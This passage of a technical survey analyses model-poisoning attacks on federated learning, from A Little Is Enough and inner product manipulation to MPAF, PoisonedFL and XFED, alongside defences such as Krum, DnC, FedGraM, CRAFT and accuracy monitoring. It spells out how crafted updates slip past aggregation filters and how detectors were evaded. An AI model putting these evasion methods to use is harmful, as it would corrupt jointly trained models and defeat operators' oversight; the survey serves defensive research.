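The second column is a theoretical estimate for ten attackers among 51 clients. It assumes that the honest values follow a bell curve and that the attackers' update passes Krum and the first stage of Bulyan. Averaging multiplies the attackers' shift by their share of the clients, so if a fifth of the clients shift by 1σ, the result moves by 0.2σ. The trimmed mean in this test kept the 31 values nearest the median. These include all ten attackers' values, while most of the discarded values are honest ones from the opposite side that would have offset the shift.

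Krum does worst because of how distances behave when a model has many weights. Suppose each of d weights varies independently among honest clients with standard deviation σ. The squared distance between two honest updates is then about 2dσ². At z = 1, the attackers' update is as far from each honest update as honest updates are from one another. But the ten attackers all send the same vector, so the distance between any two of them is zero. Krum adds up the squared distances from each update to its 39 nearest neighbours. The total is 78dσ² for an honest client but only 60dσ² for an attacker, which has nine neighbours at distance zero, so Krum picks the attackers' update.

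Averaging is still unsafe, since a single crude update can ruin the average. Baruch and colleagues suggest that an attacker who is unsure of the server's rule could have one client send such an update and the others send the disguised one.

According to the published abstract of *A Little Is Enough*, the attack works when the variance between the clients' gradients is high enough. Another reviewer for NeurIPS (2019) asked whether this made the main result a tautology, since defences naturally fail when their assumptions do. The objection is logically fair, but the assumption failed in ordinary training on a standard dataset, where nobody had arranged for the clients' gradients to differ.

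### Hidden updates and visible damage

When Baruch and colleagues write that the attack goes undetected, they mean that the aggregation rule does not remove the malicious update. The damage to the model is still visible. In their description of training, the server tests each new global model on held-out data, and a model that stops at 20% accuracy when the operator expects about 60% has obviously failed.

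The paper calls preventing convergence "not very interesting" as an attack, partly because the server would notice and could block groups of clients to find which ones were responsible. It also presents a backdoor version that stays within the same range of values and largely preserves accuracy. An untargeted attacker who wants to stay unnoticed at both observation points has to pass the filter and, separately, limit the accuracy loss.

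Hiding an update from the filter makes its effect on the global model harder to hide. The better the update passes the filter, the more of the attacker's shift reaches the model, and the more the model's accuracy falls.

### Reversing the direction of training

Filters such as Krum and the median come with a guarantee that their output lies within some distance of the true gradient. Xie, Koyejo and Gupta (2019), in *Fall of Empires*, pointed out that this is the wrong guarantee. Training makes progress only if the output points in roughly the right direction, which requires the inner product

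$$\langle g,\;F(u_1,\dots,u_n)\rangle\ge 0$$

where g is the true gradient and F the aggregation rule. If g is short, a vector can be close to it and still point the opposite way.

Xie and colleagues call their attack inner product manipulation. They assume that each attacker knows the mean of the honest gradients, and the attacker sends −ε times that mean. The ε that works depends on the filter. A small ε defeats Krum because the attackers' identical vectors lie near zero, which is close to the honest vectors when the gradient is short. A large ε defeats the median. In an example from the paper, three honest clients send −0.1, 0.1 and 0.3, with a mean of 0.1, and two attackers send −4 and −2. The median of the five is −0.1, which came from an honest client but has the opposite sign to the honest mean.

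Xie and colleagues prove that when attackers are just short of half the clients, they can reverse the median if the gradient in every weight is smaller than

$$\frac{\sigma}{\sqrt{h-1}}$$

where h is the number of honest clients and σ is at most their standard deviation in any weight. With 12 attackers among 25 clients, this is 0.29σ. The condition eventually holds, because gradients shrink as training converges. Their theorem for Krum is much more demanding. At ε = 0.1, it needs more than 884 honest clients, although in their CIFAR-10 test the attack broke Krum with 14.

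*Combining Differential Privacy and Byzantine Resilience in Distributed SGD* (2021) puts both attacks in one form. Each attacker sends the honest mean plus a multiple of an attack vector:

$$u=\bar u+\gamma\,p$$

In *A Little Is Enough*, p is minus the vector of standard deviations. In inner product manipulation, p is minus the mean, so γ = 1.1 gives the update −0.1ū. The attacker chooses both the direction p and the size γ, and the next attacks mostly refine the choice of size.

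### Fitting the update to the filter

The Fang attacks, named after the first author of *Local Model Poisoning Attacks to Byzantine-Robust Federated Learning*, are designed around the server's aggregation rule. *SoK*, a survey and benchmark by Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2025), describes the version for Krum. The attackers pool what their own clients would honestly have sent and work out whether training would raise or lower each weight. They then move every weight by the same amount λ in the opposite direction, run Krum themselves, and search for a λ at which Krum still selects their model. If the search fails, they add more copies of the crafted model so that it has close neighbours. In the benchmark, a round under this attack took 97 times as long as an ordinary one.

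The version for the trimmed mean relies on this rule discarding the lowest values, however low they are. *FedGraM* (Wu, Yang et al., 2025) describes how the attacker picks a random value just outside the honest range, on the side opposite to the direction of training. In the running example, with the range factor set to 2, that value lies between 0.35 and 0.7. The trimmed mean comes out at 0.94, the same as for −59. The new value therefore does as much damage, but no longer stands out to a filter that looks for extreme values.

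Min-Max and Min-Sum, which Shejwalkar and Houmansadr published in 2021, do not use the server's rule at all. They need the honest updates, or a good estimate of them. Min-Max looks for the largest γ at which the malicious update is no farther from any honest update than the two most distant honest updates are from each other:

$$\max_i\|u-u_i\|\;\le\;\max_{i,k}\|u_i-u_k\|$$

Min-Sum limits the sum of squared distances instead. The malicious update's total may not exceed that of the most isolated honest client.

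In the running example, the honest extremes are 0.8 apart, so Min-Max allows the attacker to send 0.7. Min-Sum allows 0.5, whose squared distances to the honest updates total 2.73, the same as for the honest client at 1.5. Neither value does much harm, because the clients mostly agree and there is only one weight. A large model gives the attacker much more room. With independent noise in each weight, Min-Max lets the attacker move about σ√d away from the honest mean ū. If the mean in each weight is a tenth of the standard deviation, ū has length 0.1σ√d, so the attacker can subtract ten times the mean and send −9ū. This update points in the opposite direction to the honest mean and is nine times as long, yet it is about as close to the honest updates as they are to one another.

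In projected gradient ascent, the attacker gets the update's direction from the model's actual errors and doesn't have to infer it from what honest clients send. *Back to the Drawing Board* (Shejwalkar, Houmansadr and colleagues, 2021) describes an attacker who trains the current global model on ordinary data to increase its error, then adjusts the length of the resulting update until it passes the server's rule.

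| Attack | What the attacker must know | What it keeps within bounds |
|---|---|---|
| A Little Is Enough | Mean and spread of honest updates, or an estimate from its own clients | Distance from the mean in each weight |
| Inner product manipulation | Mean honest update | Length of the update if ε is small; nothing if ε is large |
| Fang, for Krum | The rule and the direction of honest training | The Krum score |
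| Fang, for the trimmed mean | The rule, the direction of training and the honest range in each weight | Distance outside that range |
| Min-Max | Honest updates | Greatest distance to any honest update |
| Min-Sum | Honest updates | Sum of squared distances to honest updates |
| Projected gradient ascent | The global model, ordinary data and the rule | Length of the update |

Every entry in the last column is a property of the update. None of these attacks limits how far the global model's accuracy may fall.

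### How the attacks perform in recent benchmarks

These attacks are now five to seven years old, and researchers use them as standard tests for new defences. Their disguise limits the damage they do. Zhang and colleagues tested 15 attacks, eight of which alter updates, against 17 defences. On CIFAR-10, averaged over the defences, two training methods and both IID and non-IID data, *A Little Is Enough* had an attack impact of 1.1 points, while inner product manipulation, Min-Max and Min-Sum each had an impact of between 5 and 6 points. The impact was 17.0 points for sign flipping, 20.7 for the Fang attack and 20.9 for plain random noise.

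One reason is that averaging over many defences favours crude attacks. Noise does little harm when the filter is good but ruins the model when it is poor, whereas a disguised update does moderate harm in both cases. The results also depend on the task. On handwritten digits, the same seven attacks each lowered accuracy by 29 to 39 points. Zhang and colleagues attribute the weak results of *A Little Is Enough* on CIFAR-10 to the small z that its formula produces. With ten attackers among 50 clients, the reviewer's version of the formula gives a z of only 0.25.

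A larger z and more attackers change the results. In *Compression Footprints as Security Signals for Model-Poisoning Defense in Federated Learning*, Shome and Eiers (2026) fixed z at 1 and gave the attacker nine of 25 clients, all with IID data. The table shows the remaining accuracy on CIFAR-10, in percent, where guessing gives 10%. DnC and CRAFT are newer filters.

| Rule | A Little Is Enough | Inner product manipulation (ε = 10) | Min-Max | Min-Sum |
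|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average | 52.3 | 10.0 | 19.4 | 23.5 |
| Median | 34.8 | 14.0 | 10.9 | 10.0 |
| Trimmed mean | 40.5 | 10.0 | 22.0 | 10.0 |
| Krum | 23.7 | 48.0 | 17.7 | 10.0 |
| Bulyan | 23.7 | 43.8 | 10.1 | 13.2 |
| DnC | 57.3 | 51.3 | 58.8 | 59.9 |
| CRAFT | 58.8 | 54.1 | 57.8 | 58.4 |

The old results hold up well. Averaging still beats the four classic filters against *A Little Is Enough*, and Krum does badly. A large ε breaks the median but not Krum, as Xie and colleagues found. Under Min-Max and Min-Sum, models trained with most of the classic filters do little better than guessing. Bulyan's results are weaker evidence than they seem, since its guarantee would require 39 clients for nine attackers.

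No attack in the table does the most damage against every aggregation rule. Özfatura and colleagues attribute this to the quantity each attack controls. Some attacks pass filters that check each weight and others pass filters that check distances, but few pass both. Their own attack has one part that changes a small set of weights to which the network is especially sensitive, and another that shifts weights slowly over many rounds. It reduced accuracy by up to 55% on IID data and could make training diverge on non-IID data, even though the attackers didn't know the server's rule.

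The same work describes a simple way to limit these attackers. Clients can send momentum, a running average of their recent gradients, instead of the latest gradient. If each new gradient has a weight of 0.1 in the average and the noise is independent from round to round, the noise falls to about 23% of its former size while the signal stays the same. An attacker who hides in the noise then has to stay much closer to the honest mean. But momentum reduces only the variation due to the random choice of examples, not the differences between clients' datasets.

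### Filters that measure something else

The better recent filters measure properties that the older attacks do not control. DnC (divide-and-conquer) looks for the direction in which the updates vary most and removes the clients farthest out along it. This works because attackers who all send the same vector are displaced along the same line. If the noise is independent across 1.66 million weights and the attackers shift each weight by only 1σ (z = 1), they are about 1,290σ from the honest mean along that line, while honest clients vary by about 1σ.

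Real updates are less tidy, especially when data are non-IID and honest clients also differ along a few main directions. In the benchmark by Zhang and colleagues, DnC averaged 95.1% on digits with IID data and 66.1% with non-IID data when clients sent an update after every training step. DnC also needs to know roughly how many attackers there are. Zhang and colleagues conclude that almost no defence is robust on non-IID data. Only FLTrust averaged around 80%. Its server trains on a small clean dataset of its own and gives more weight to client updates that point the same way as the server's update.

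FedGraM also uses trusted data, but only one example of each class. The server feeds these examples to every uploaded model and measures how similar the model's internal representations of different classes are. A useful model keeps the classes apart, so the server discards the 30% of models that separate them worst and averages the rest. Because this checks each model for damage, resembling honest updates in distance or length does not protect a corrupted one.

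Wu and colleagues tested FedGraM on CIFAR-10 with 500 clients, 15% of them malicious. Against *A Little Is Enough*, FedGraM reached 72.6% accuracy and the trimmed mean reached 48.8%. Against Min-Max, they reached 73.1% and 50.8%. These figures are the highest accuracy at any point in training, which overstates every method's performance. FedGraM requires the server to inspect individual models, so it is incompatible with ordinary secure aggregation.

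An attacker who knows about FedGraM can evade it. Wu and colleagues trained malicious models to spread the representations of all examples as far apart as possible without learning to classify anything. These models passed FedGraM's check, and accuracy fell to 22.0% when the data was divided most evenly. But the malicious models were so far from the honest ones that applying a trimmed mean afterwards brought accuracy back up to 72.3%. To get past both filters, an attacker would need a model that separates the classes, stays close to the other models and still does harm. Wu and colleagues did not test such an attack.

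In CRAFT, a method by Shome and Eiers, the server compresses each update in a way that loses some detail, decompresses it, and records five measurements, such as how much the update changed and how small the compressed file was. Honest updates tend to produce similar measurements, so CRAFT gives each client less weight the farther its measurements are from those of the majority, and then takes a weighted median. It was the best of seven rules in seven of 18 combinations of dataset and attack, and within 1.7 points of the best in the others. Unlike DnC, it doesn't need the number of attackers as an input.

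Shome and Eiers argue that an attacker faces a trade-off, because an update that barely changes the measurements is also less likely to affect the model much. That is plausible for a single round, but *A Little Is Enough* relies on small effects that add up over many rounds, and the argument does not rule out a weaker version run over more rounds. Their test of an attacker who knows the defence was also narrow, because the attacker could adjust only the strength of inner product manipulation. Even so, this attacker did noticeably more damage than the standard attack on Fashion-MNIST, one of the three datasets.

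Attackers can also vary their behaviour over time. *EnCAgg* (Zhang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) considers clients that send honest updates in some rounds to earn trust and malicious ones in others, so the number of malicious updates keeps changing. A filter that always removes a fixed share of updates then removes too many when few clients attack and too few when many do. The paper's defence groups similar updates together and uses at least two clients that the server already knows to be honest to identify the honest group. A company that runs some of the clients itself could meet that condition, but a server that knows nothing about its clients could not.

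## Fabricated updates from clients that do no training

Most of the attacks in the previous section start from honest updates and shift them. A fake client, which the attacker creates, holds no genuine data and does no training, so it has no honest update to shift. The server still accepts what it sends, because an update is just a list of numbers of the right length.

A fake client's one source of information is the current global model, which the server sends it in every round it joins. The attacker can subtract one global model from the next to get G<sub>t−1</sub> − G<sub>t−2</sub>, the combined update of the previous round. *MPAF* (Cao and Gong, 2022) describes two simple attacks that need no more than this. In one, the fake clients send greatly enlarged random noise. In the other, the "history attack", they reverse the sign of the previous round's combined update, scale it up and send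 it back.

### The price of a client

To corrupt an honest client's update, the attacker must control a real device, either by getting malware past its defences or by paying for access to one that somebody else has infected. Fake phones, by contrast, can run in Android emulators, and one computer can run many of them.

*Fake or Compromised?* (Mozaffari, Choudhary and Houmansadr, 2024) illustrates the difference in cost between fake and compromised clients. It assumes that a hijacked device costs $1 and that only one in 100 has the app the attacker is targeting. An attacker who wants 100 compromised clients with real data must then buy 10,000 devices for $10,000 and discard 9,900 of them. Any 100 devices can serve as fake clients, so 100 fake clients cost $100. The hundredfold difference follows directly from the assumed 1%, and emulators would presumably be cheaper still.

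### MPAF

In MPAF, the attacker picks a base model B that performs badly, such as one with random weights. In every round, each fake client sends

$$u_i=\lambda\,(B-G_{t-1})$$

which points from the current global model towards the base model. The factor λ makes the update larger, and Cao and Gong set it to a million.

Suppose a weight is 0.8 in the global model and 0.1 in the base model. Each fake client sends −700,000 for that weight. One of Cao and Gong's set-ups has 1,000 genuine clients and 100 fake ones, and the server multiplies the average update by 0.01 before applying it. The fake clients therefore move the weight by about −636, far past the base model's value. With plain averaging, fake clients numbering 1% of the genuine ones reduced accuracy to the level of guessing.

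Under the median or trimmed mean, the size of the fake values hardly matters, but they still occupy one end of the sorted list. On Purchase, a dataset of shopping records in 100 classes, MPAF with 10% fake clients lowered accuracy under the trimmed mean by 32%, even though the server knew the number of fake clients. The noise and history attacks lowered accuracy by at most 4%.

Limiting the length of updates also helped only partly. Cao and Gong combined a length limit with the trimmed mean on Fashion-MNIST, a set of clothing images. The best accuracy they could reach under attack was 68%, compared with 85% without an attack or a limit. A tighter limit restrains the fake clients more but also shortens honest updates. Mozaffari and colleagues also found that, under a fixed limit, honest updates shrink as training converges while fake ones stay at the maximum length. In their CIFAR-10 test,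 the fake updates had more influence than the honest ones after about round 1,500 of 2,000.

### Why a fixed direction matters

Cao and Gong suspected that the noise and history attacks fail because their effects cancel out over many rounds. A short calculation shows how much difference this could make. Suppose that the attackers move one weight by a distance a in each round, after any filtering, and let s<sub>t</sub> be +1 or −1 depending on the direction. After T rounds, the total displacement is

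$$D_T=a\sum_{t=1}^{T}s_t$$

If the direction never changes, this is aT. If it is random in each round, the average displacement is zero and its typical size is

$$\sqrt{\mathbb{E}[D_T^2]}=a\sqrt{T}$$

After 1,000 rounds, pushes in the fixed direction have moved the weight by 1,000a, and pushes in random directions have moved it by about 32a. Even if a filter removed 90% of each fixed push, the weight would still move by 100a.

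Real attacks lie between these extremes. If each round has a probability r of reversing the previous direction, the typical displacement over many rounds is roughly

$$a\sqrt{T\,\frac{1-r}{r}}$$

For 1,000 rounds, this gives 95a when r is 10% and 43a when r is 35%. The calculation leaves out the honest clients, who start each round from the displaced model and tend to pull it back, which is easier when the drift is slow.

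*Model Poisoning Attacks to Federated Learning via Multi-Round Consistency* (Xie, Fang and Gong, 2024) measured these reversals while training a digit classifier with the trimmed mean. (This Xie is not the one who proposed inner product manipulation.) Under the Fang attack, about 10% of the signs reversed from one round to the next for nearly the first 1,000 rounds, and the model's error was high. The rate later rose above 40%, and the model recovered.

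MPAF's rate was always above 35%, even though Cao and Gong had designed it to be consistent. The attack always pulls weights toward the same base model, but the pull on a weight reverses whenever the weight crosses its value in that model.

### PoisonedFL

Xie and colleagues therefore designed an attack, PoisonedFL, that fixes the direction itself. At the start, the attacker tosses a coin for each weight to decide whether to push it up or down, and keeps these signs for the whole of training. Every fake client sends

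$$u_i=k_t\odot s$$

where s is the list of signs, k<sub>t</sub> is a list of sizes for round t, and ⊙ means multiplying the two lists entry by entry. The random direction needs no knowledge of the task, because moving a trained network far enough in almost any direction ruins it.

The attacker must choose sizes that will pass a filter it can't see. To imitate the relative sizes in honest updates, it takes the last change in the global model, subtracts an estimate of the fake clients' contribution, and ignores the signs of what is left. It then scales the whole update to a multiple of the length of that last change, starting at eight times.

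The attacker next checks whether the fake updates are getting through. To do this, it takes the global model that the server sends out and counts how many weights have moved in the chosen direction over the past 50 rounds. If the filter had blocked all the fake updates, each weight would have a 50% chance of matching that direction. In a model with 1.66 million weights, the share of matches would be so close to 50% that a share of 50.1% is significant at the 1% level. If the result is not significant, the attacker multiplies the scale by 0.7 and continues.

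The main experiments had 1,200 genuine clients and 240 fake ones, and the server selected a tenth of all clients in each round. The table shows the attack impact on CIFAR-10 in percentage points. FLAME is a filter that removes outlying updates.

| Rule | Random noise | MPAF | PoisonedFL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average | 55.8 | 55.8 | 55.9 |
| Median | 3.0 | 26.6 | 55.5 |
| Trimmed mean | 0.1 | 33.1 | 55.3 |
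| Norm bounding | −0.3 | 55.0 | 55.0 |
| Multi-Krum | 0.2 | 0.0 | 55.3 |
| FLTrust | −0.3 | −0.8 | 54.0 |
| FLAME | −1.1 | −0.5 | 42.6 |

At an impact of about 55 points, this model does no better than chance. MPAF fails against Multi-Krum, FLTrust and FLAME, which can reject or discount a whole update, whereas PoisonedFL adjusts the size of its updates until enough gets through. In 32 of the 40 combinations of five datasets and eight defences, PoisonedFL did more damage than any of the seven older attacks, although five of those attacks had access to every genuine client's update.

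Consistency also makes the fake clients detectable, because an honest client's update changes sign in many weights from round to round and a PoisonedFL client's never does. Xie and colleagues built a detector that accurately identified the fake clients by counting these changes. They then evaded it by reversing a random 8% of the signs in each round and making those entries tiny. In the calculation above, this reduces the displacement after 1,000 rounds only from 1,000a to about 920a. A second detector flagged clients that send nearly identical updates, but adding enough random noise to the sizes of the entries defeated it. Neither detector works with ordinary secure aggregation.

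The global model also moves unusually far from its starting point, and the server can measure this distance without inspecting any client. Shrinking the total movement to a set length reduced the error, but the error remained high because the movement was still in the wrong direction.

### Attackers who do not coordinate

All the fake clients in MPAF and PoisonedFL follow one controller. *XFED* (Mouri, Ridowan and Adnan, 2026) instead considers malware that infects real devices, which never communicate with one another. These compromised clients do train. Each has access to its own data, its training code and the global models it has received, but not to the server's rule or any other client's update.

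Each infected client first computes an honest result φ, then moves it backwards by a distance μ:

$$\varphi_{\text{bad}}=\varphi-\mu\,\frac{\varphi}{\|\varphi\|}$$

Choosing μ is difficult because the attackers can't see how much honest clients differ. XFED estimates μ from past changes in the global model. For each weight, the malware takes the median change per round and adds four times the typical deviation from that median. μ is the length of the vector these values form. The attackers still push in similar directions because they all start from the same global model and follow the same procedure.

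Mouri and colleagues tested plain averaging and nine defences with 20% malicious clients. The table gives the attack impact on CIFAR-10, with 50 clients and 255 rounds. FoolsGold reduces the influence of clients whose updates resemble one another, and the last three rows cover other filters that screen for unusual updates.

| Rule | XFED | MPAF | PoisonedFL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average | 76.5 | 76.5 | 62.4 |
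| Median | 26.1 | 8.9 | 38.2 |
| Trimmed mean | 51.2 | 8.3 | 50.9 |
| Multi-Krum | 21.9 | 6.4 | 3.5 |
| FLTrust | 8.8 | 9.4 | 6.1 |
| FLAME | 67.5 | 11.5 | 8.9 |
| FoolsGold | 53.6 | 52.2 | 10.6 |
| Clipped clustering | 63.2 | 6.7 | 5.6 |
| SignGuard | 28.4 | 11.7 | 7.2 |
| FreqFed | 29.9 | 9.8 | 5.3 |

FLTrust kept XFED's impact below nine points on every dataset, but it needs balanced trusted data. When Mouri and colleagues skewed the trusted data towards some classes on Purchase, accuracy fell from 73.9% to 61.9%.

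The results for PoisonedFL contradict those of Xie and colleagues, who introduced it. Its impact under Multi-Krum is 3.5 points here, compared with 55.3 in their paper. Mouri and colleagues attribute this to its sensitivity to settings and its poor fit with small groups of clients. The shorter training may also matter, since the effect of pushing in a fixed direction takes time to accumulate. In a larger test on the Purchase dataset, with 10,000 clients and 500 rounds, PoisonedFL's impact was 41 points under Multi-Krum but only 3.6 under FLTrust, for which Xie and colleagues reported 46 on the same dataset. Neither the number of clients nor their type seems enough to explain that gap, so PoisonedFL's success against FLTrust is uncertain.

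### Are fake clients weaker than compromised ones?

Mozaffari and colleagues compared the two on CIFAR-10, with non-IID data and about 1,000 real clients. They also tried a hybrid attack, in which the attacker compromises a few real clients, trains an image generator on their data and gives the synthetic images to fake clients. The table shows each attack's assumed cost and its impact when 10% of all clients are malicious.

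| Attackers | Cost | Median | Trimmed mean | Multi-Krum | Norm bounding |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 112 fake | $112 | 27.0 | 39.8 | 1.3 | 26.3 |
| 1 compromised, 110 fake | $111 | 42.5 | 54.2 | 35.2 | 29.4 |
| 5 compromised, 106 fake | $500 | 42.6 | 55.8 | 47.8 | 34.1 |
| 100 compromised | $10,000 | 43.0 | 55.8 | 49.3 | 37.1 |

Purely fake clients did the least damage under every rule. But five compromised clients were almost as useful to the attacker as 100, so fake clients mainly lack realistic data from which to craft their updates. The data also need variety. When the attacker copied the five clients' images instead of generating new ones, the impact under Multi-Krum fell from 47.8 points to 6.5.

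The comparison tested purely fake clients only with MPAF, while the others used attacks optimised against each rule. It therefore shows that MPAF is weaker, but PoisonedFL may not be. Fake clients can also obtain data. Xie and colleagues reconstructed synthetic training images from the first 40 global models alone, before any attack began. A digit classifier trained on these images misclassified only 9.9% of genuine ones. An attacker could often use public data as well.

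### Free-riders

Some clients, called free-riders, fabricate updates without meaning to do harm. They want the finished model, or a payment for taking part, without contributing data or computation. *Rethinking the Defense Against Free-rider Attack* (2022) gives the example of banks that jointly train a model to assess loans, where one bank sends fake updates and receives a model trained on the others' records. Free-riders need training to succeed because a ruined model would be worthless to them.

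The simplest method is to return the global model unchanged, which amounts to an update of zero. If free-riders claim to hold 10% of the training examples, FedAvg gives the honest updates only 90% of the weight, so the model moves nine-tenths as far in that round. *Free-rider Attacks on Model Aggregation in Federated Learning* (Fraboni, Vidal and Lorenzi, 2020) proved that, on average, training still converges to the model the honest clients would have produced alone. The proof treats each client's error as quadratic near that client's best model. The final model's random variation grows with the share of examples the free-riders claim to hold.

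A server can easily spot an update of zero, so free-riders may add random noise. In *Free-riders in Federated Learning* (Lin, Du and Liu, 2019), the more elaborate "delta weights" attack repeats the last change in the global model:

$$u_i=G_{t-1}-G_{t-2}$$

In the history attack described earlier, the client sends the same quantity with a minus sign and a large multiplier, to undo the group's progress rather than imitate it.

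The trace each leaves depends on this choice of sign and size. An effective saboteur's updates lower accuracy on held-out data. A delta-weights update resembles genuine progress, and Lin and colleagues expect it to pass most checks for a drop in performance. Fraboni and colleagues point out that outlier filters are also poorly suited to catching free-riders, who try not to disturb training. The server has to look for signs that a client did no training, such as an unusually small spread among the numbers in its update. Lin and colleagues added a measure of this spread to an existing anomaly detector to catch delta weights.

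However, Jimenez-Gutierrez and colleagues note that free-riding can still reduce accuracy when clients send noisy or unchanged parameters. A proof about where training eventually converges gives little assurance when an operator stops after a fixed number of rounds.

### Identity checks and their limits

Registering many fake clients is a Sybil attack. It undermines the guarantees of robust aggregation because the attacker can choose the share of bad clients if registration is unrestricted. With 1,000 genuine clients, 1,001 fake ones form a majority, so rules that rely on an honest majority can no longer be trusted.

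The most direct defence is to check that each client is a genuine device or a known organisation before it joins. According to Mozaffari and colleagues, large applications such as Gboard and Siri have protections that stop fake clients from joining in large numbers, while applications built on third-party code may not. In cross-silo training, the server usually knows every participant, so an attacker has little chance of adding fake clients.

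But a client can pass an identity check without training honestly. An infected phone running XFED would pass because it belongs to a real user, and so would a bank that joins under its own name and free-rides. A device check might also accept some of the "fake" clients in Mozaffari and colleagues' price calculation, because they are real hijacked devices on which the attacker installs the app and supplies synthetic data. These checks therefore raise the price of each malicious client but do not firmly limit their number.

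A server can also use FoolsGold to look for Sybils in the updates themselves. It assumes that clients under one controller send similar updates while honest clients' updates differ. In the tests by Mouri and colleagues, FoolsGold held MPAF's impact to 4.4 points on handwritten digits but let it reach 52.2 on CIFAR-10, even though MPAF's fake clients all send the same vector and should be easy to detect. Against XFED on the digits, FoolsGold performed poorly when there were few attackers, better when there were more, and worse again at the highest shares of attackers.

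## Why untargeted damage shows in the global model's performance

An untargeted attacker wants to lower the global model's accuracy on ordinary inputs, which operators also measure to check whether training is working. The attacker can disguise an update, but anyone who tests the model on held-out data will notice a large drop in accuracy, such as 30 points.

Baruch and colleagues dismissed untargeted attacks partly for this reason. They also argued that the attacker gains no future benefit from a ruined model, but that argument is weaker because a company may profit when a rival's product fails. Chen and colleagues add that participants may lose confidence in a disrupted system and leave it.

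In the NIST taxonomy, Vassilev and colleagues call availability poisoning "usually detectable" because it greatly lowers standard measures such as accuracy, precision and recall. They add that detecting it at testing or deployment may be less desirable than preventing it during training. They are writing about machine learning in general, where a developer may test a model only after training, whereas a federated server has a new global model after every round and can test each one. Their judgement also assumes a large drop in performance, since a small one can pass for ordinary variation.

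### From a fall in accuracy to a response

Monitoring starts with a test of each new global model on held-out data. The precision of this test depends on the number of examples. If the true accuracy is p and the server has N independent examples, the standard error of the measured accuracy is

$$\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{N}}$$

At 80% accuracy, the standard error of the measured accuracy is 4 points with 100 test examples and 0.4 points with 10,000. A fall from 80% to 75% could easily be chance on the smaller set, but not on the larger one.

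A server without data can ask the clients to test the model. Each client sets aside some of its own examples and reports how many the model classified correctly. The server needs only the totals, so this works with secure aggregation. Byzantine clients can lie, but their influence is limited if the server knows how many test examples each client may count. Suppose that 10 of 100 clients are malicious, all 100 have test sets of the same size, and accuracy has fallen from 80% to 60%. If the malicious clients all report 100%, the average is 64%, and the fall is still obvious. They could also raise a false alarm by reporting 0% when accuracy is still 80%, which would lower the average to 72%.

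The server then compares the result with earlier rounds. A sudden attack on a healthy model causes a sudden drop in accuracy, but an attack that begins in the first round may cause no drop. "Local Model Poisoning Attacks to Byzantine-Robust Federated Learning", which introduced the Fang attacks, considers a server that returns to an earlier model whenever the training error rises unusually. It reports no such rise when the attackers took part in every round, because the error kept falling until training converged, though it ended higher than it would have without the attack. To notice this, the operator needs to compare the model's accuracy with something outside the training run, such as the accuracy of a similar model or of one trained by a few trusted clients.

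If the operator decides that something is wrong, the server can return to a saved model. Saving the model after every round takes little storage when models are small. A model with 1.66 million weights takes up about 6.6 megabytes at four bytes per weight, so a thousand rounds need less than 7 gigabytes. The operator may have to go back further than the last good test result, since a slow attack starts corrupting the model before anyone can see the damage.

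Restoring a model doesn't remove the clients that damaged it, and they can damage it again when training resumes. The last step is therefore to exclude suspected clients. Baruch and colleagues suggest that the server block subsets of the clients and observe the effect on training.

### Accuracy over many rounds

The model's accuracy after a single round can be a misleading measure of an attack, especially when the server selects clients at random. If five of 100 clients are malicious and the server picks ten each round, about 58% of rounds will include no attacker. The model can recover in those rounds and deteriorate in the others, so its accuracy in the final round depends partly on chance.

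Chen and colleagues therefore measure the damage over the last 10% of rounds. Let a<sub>t</sub> be the accuracy in round t of a run without the attack, â<sub>t</sub> the accuracy under attack, and L the set of final rounds. The loss in each round and its average are

$$d_t=a_t-\hat a_t,\qquad \mu=\frac{1}{|L|}\sum_{t\in L}d_t$$

and the measure of instability is

$$\sigma=\sqrt{\frac{1}{|L|}\sum_{t\in L}(d_t-\mu)^2}$$

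Chen and colleagues call σ a variance, although their formula gives a standard deviation. Suppose there are ten final rounds. One attack lowers performance by 10 points in every round, so μ is 10 and σ is 0. Another lowers it by 50 points in two rounds and has no effect in the other eight, so μ is again 10 but σ is 20. Measuring only the last round would put the second attack's impact at either 0 or 50 points.

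The paper defines these measures for untargeted attacks but reports experimental results only for backdoors. An operator with only one run can't calculate them directly, but can track the average and spread of the model's accuracy. Chen and colleagues advise providers to watch for both lost accuracy and instability over time. Instability alone is weak evidence of an attack, because accuracy also fluctuates when honest clients have non-IID data and the selection of clients changes between rounds.

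Many experiments instead report the best model from the whole run. Baruch and colleagues return the model with the highest accuracy on the test set, and Wu and colleagues record the highest accuracy that the global model reached. This convention assumes that the server tests the model every round and can go back to a saved version. If a model reaches 70% accuracy in round 200 and an attack then reduces it to 10%, the published figure is 70%. That figure is appropriate for an operator who monitors training in this way, but far too high for one who deploys the model from the last round. It is also slightly too high in either case, because the same test data are used to choose the model and to evaluate it.

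Keeping the best model limits the damage but doesn't always prevent it. Fang et al. tested this against their attacks on handwritten digits, with attackers who had full knowledge and took part in every round. The attacks raised the lowest error reached at any point from 10% to 70% under Krum, from 6% to 18% under the trimmed mean and from 6% to 32% under the median, so these runs had no undamaged model to go back to.

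### Filters that use held-out data

A server with held-out data can also test the updates on it in each round, before combining them. This idea is older than federated learning. Vassilev and colleagues describe RONI, a method from spam filtering that leaves out a training example if adding it lowers the model's accuracy.

"Local Model Poisoning Attacks to Byzantine-Robust Federated Learning", which introduced the Fang attacks, adapts RONI to judge clients. For each client, the server computes the new global model with and without that client's update and compares the two on the held-out data. Error-based rejection removes the clients whose updates raise the error rate most, while loss-based rejection removes those whose updates most raise the loss, the continuous measure of error that training minimises. The server removes as many clients as it believes could be malicious, then applies its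 usual aggregation rule to the rest.

The designers tested both filters on handwritten digits with 100 clients, 20 of them malicious, and 100 held-out examples. The table gives the global model's error in percent.

| Rule and attack | No attack, no filter | Attack, no filter | Error-based | Loss-based | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Krum, attack designed for Krum | 14 | 72 | 62 | 58 | 48 |
| Trimmed mean, attack designed for the trimmed mean | 12 | 23 | 21 | 12 | 12 |
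| Median, attack designed for the trimmed mean | 13 | 19 | 25 | 13 | 14 |

Loss-based rejection removed the damage under the trimmed mean and the median, while error-based rejection barely reduced it in one case and increased it in the other. This is probably because leaving out one client in 100 always changes the loss slightly but seldom changes even one prediction, and the error rate on 100 examples can change only in steps of one percentage point.

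Neither filter protected Krum, because the attackers in this test sent nearly identical updates. If the server leaves out one of these updates, Krum can select another, so no single attacker appears to do any harm.

Xie, Koyejo and Gupta (2018), in *Zeno*, test each update by itself. (They are the team that later proposed inner product manipulation.) In terms of updates rather than gradients, Zeno's score is

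$$\text{score}(u)=\ell(G)-\ell(G+u)-c\,\|u\|^2$$

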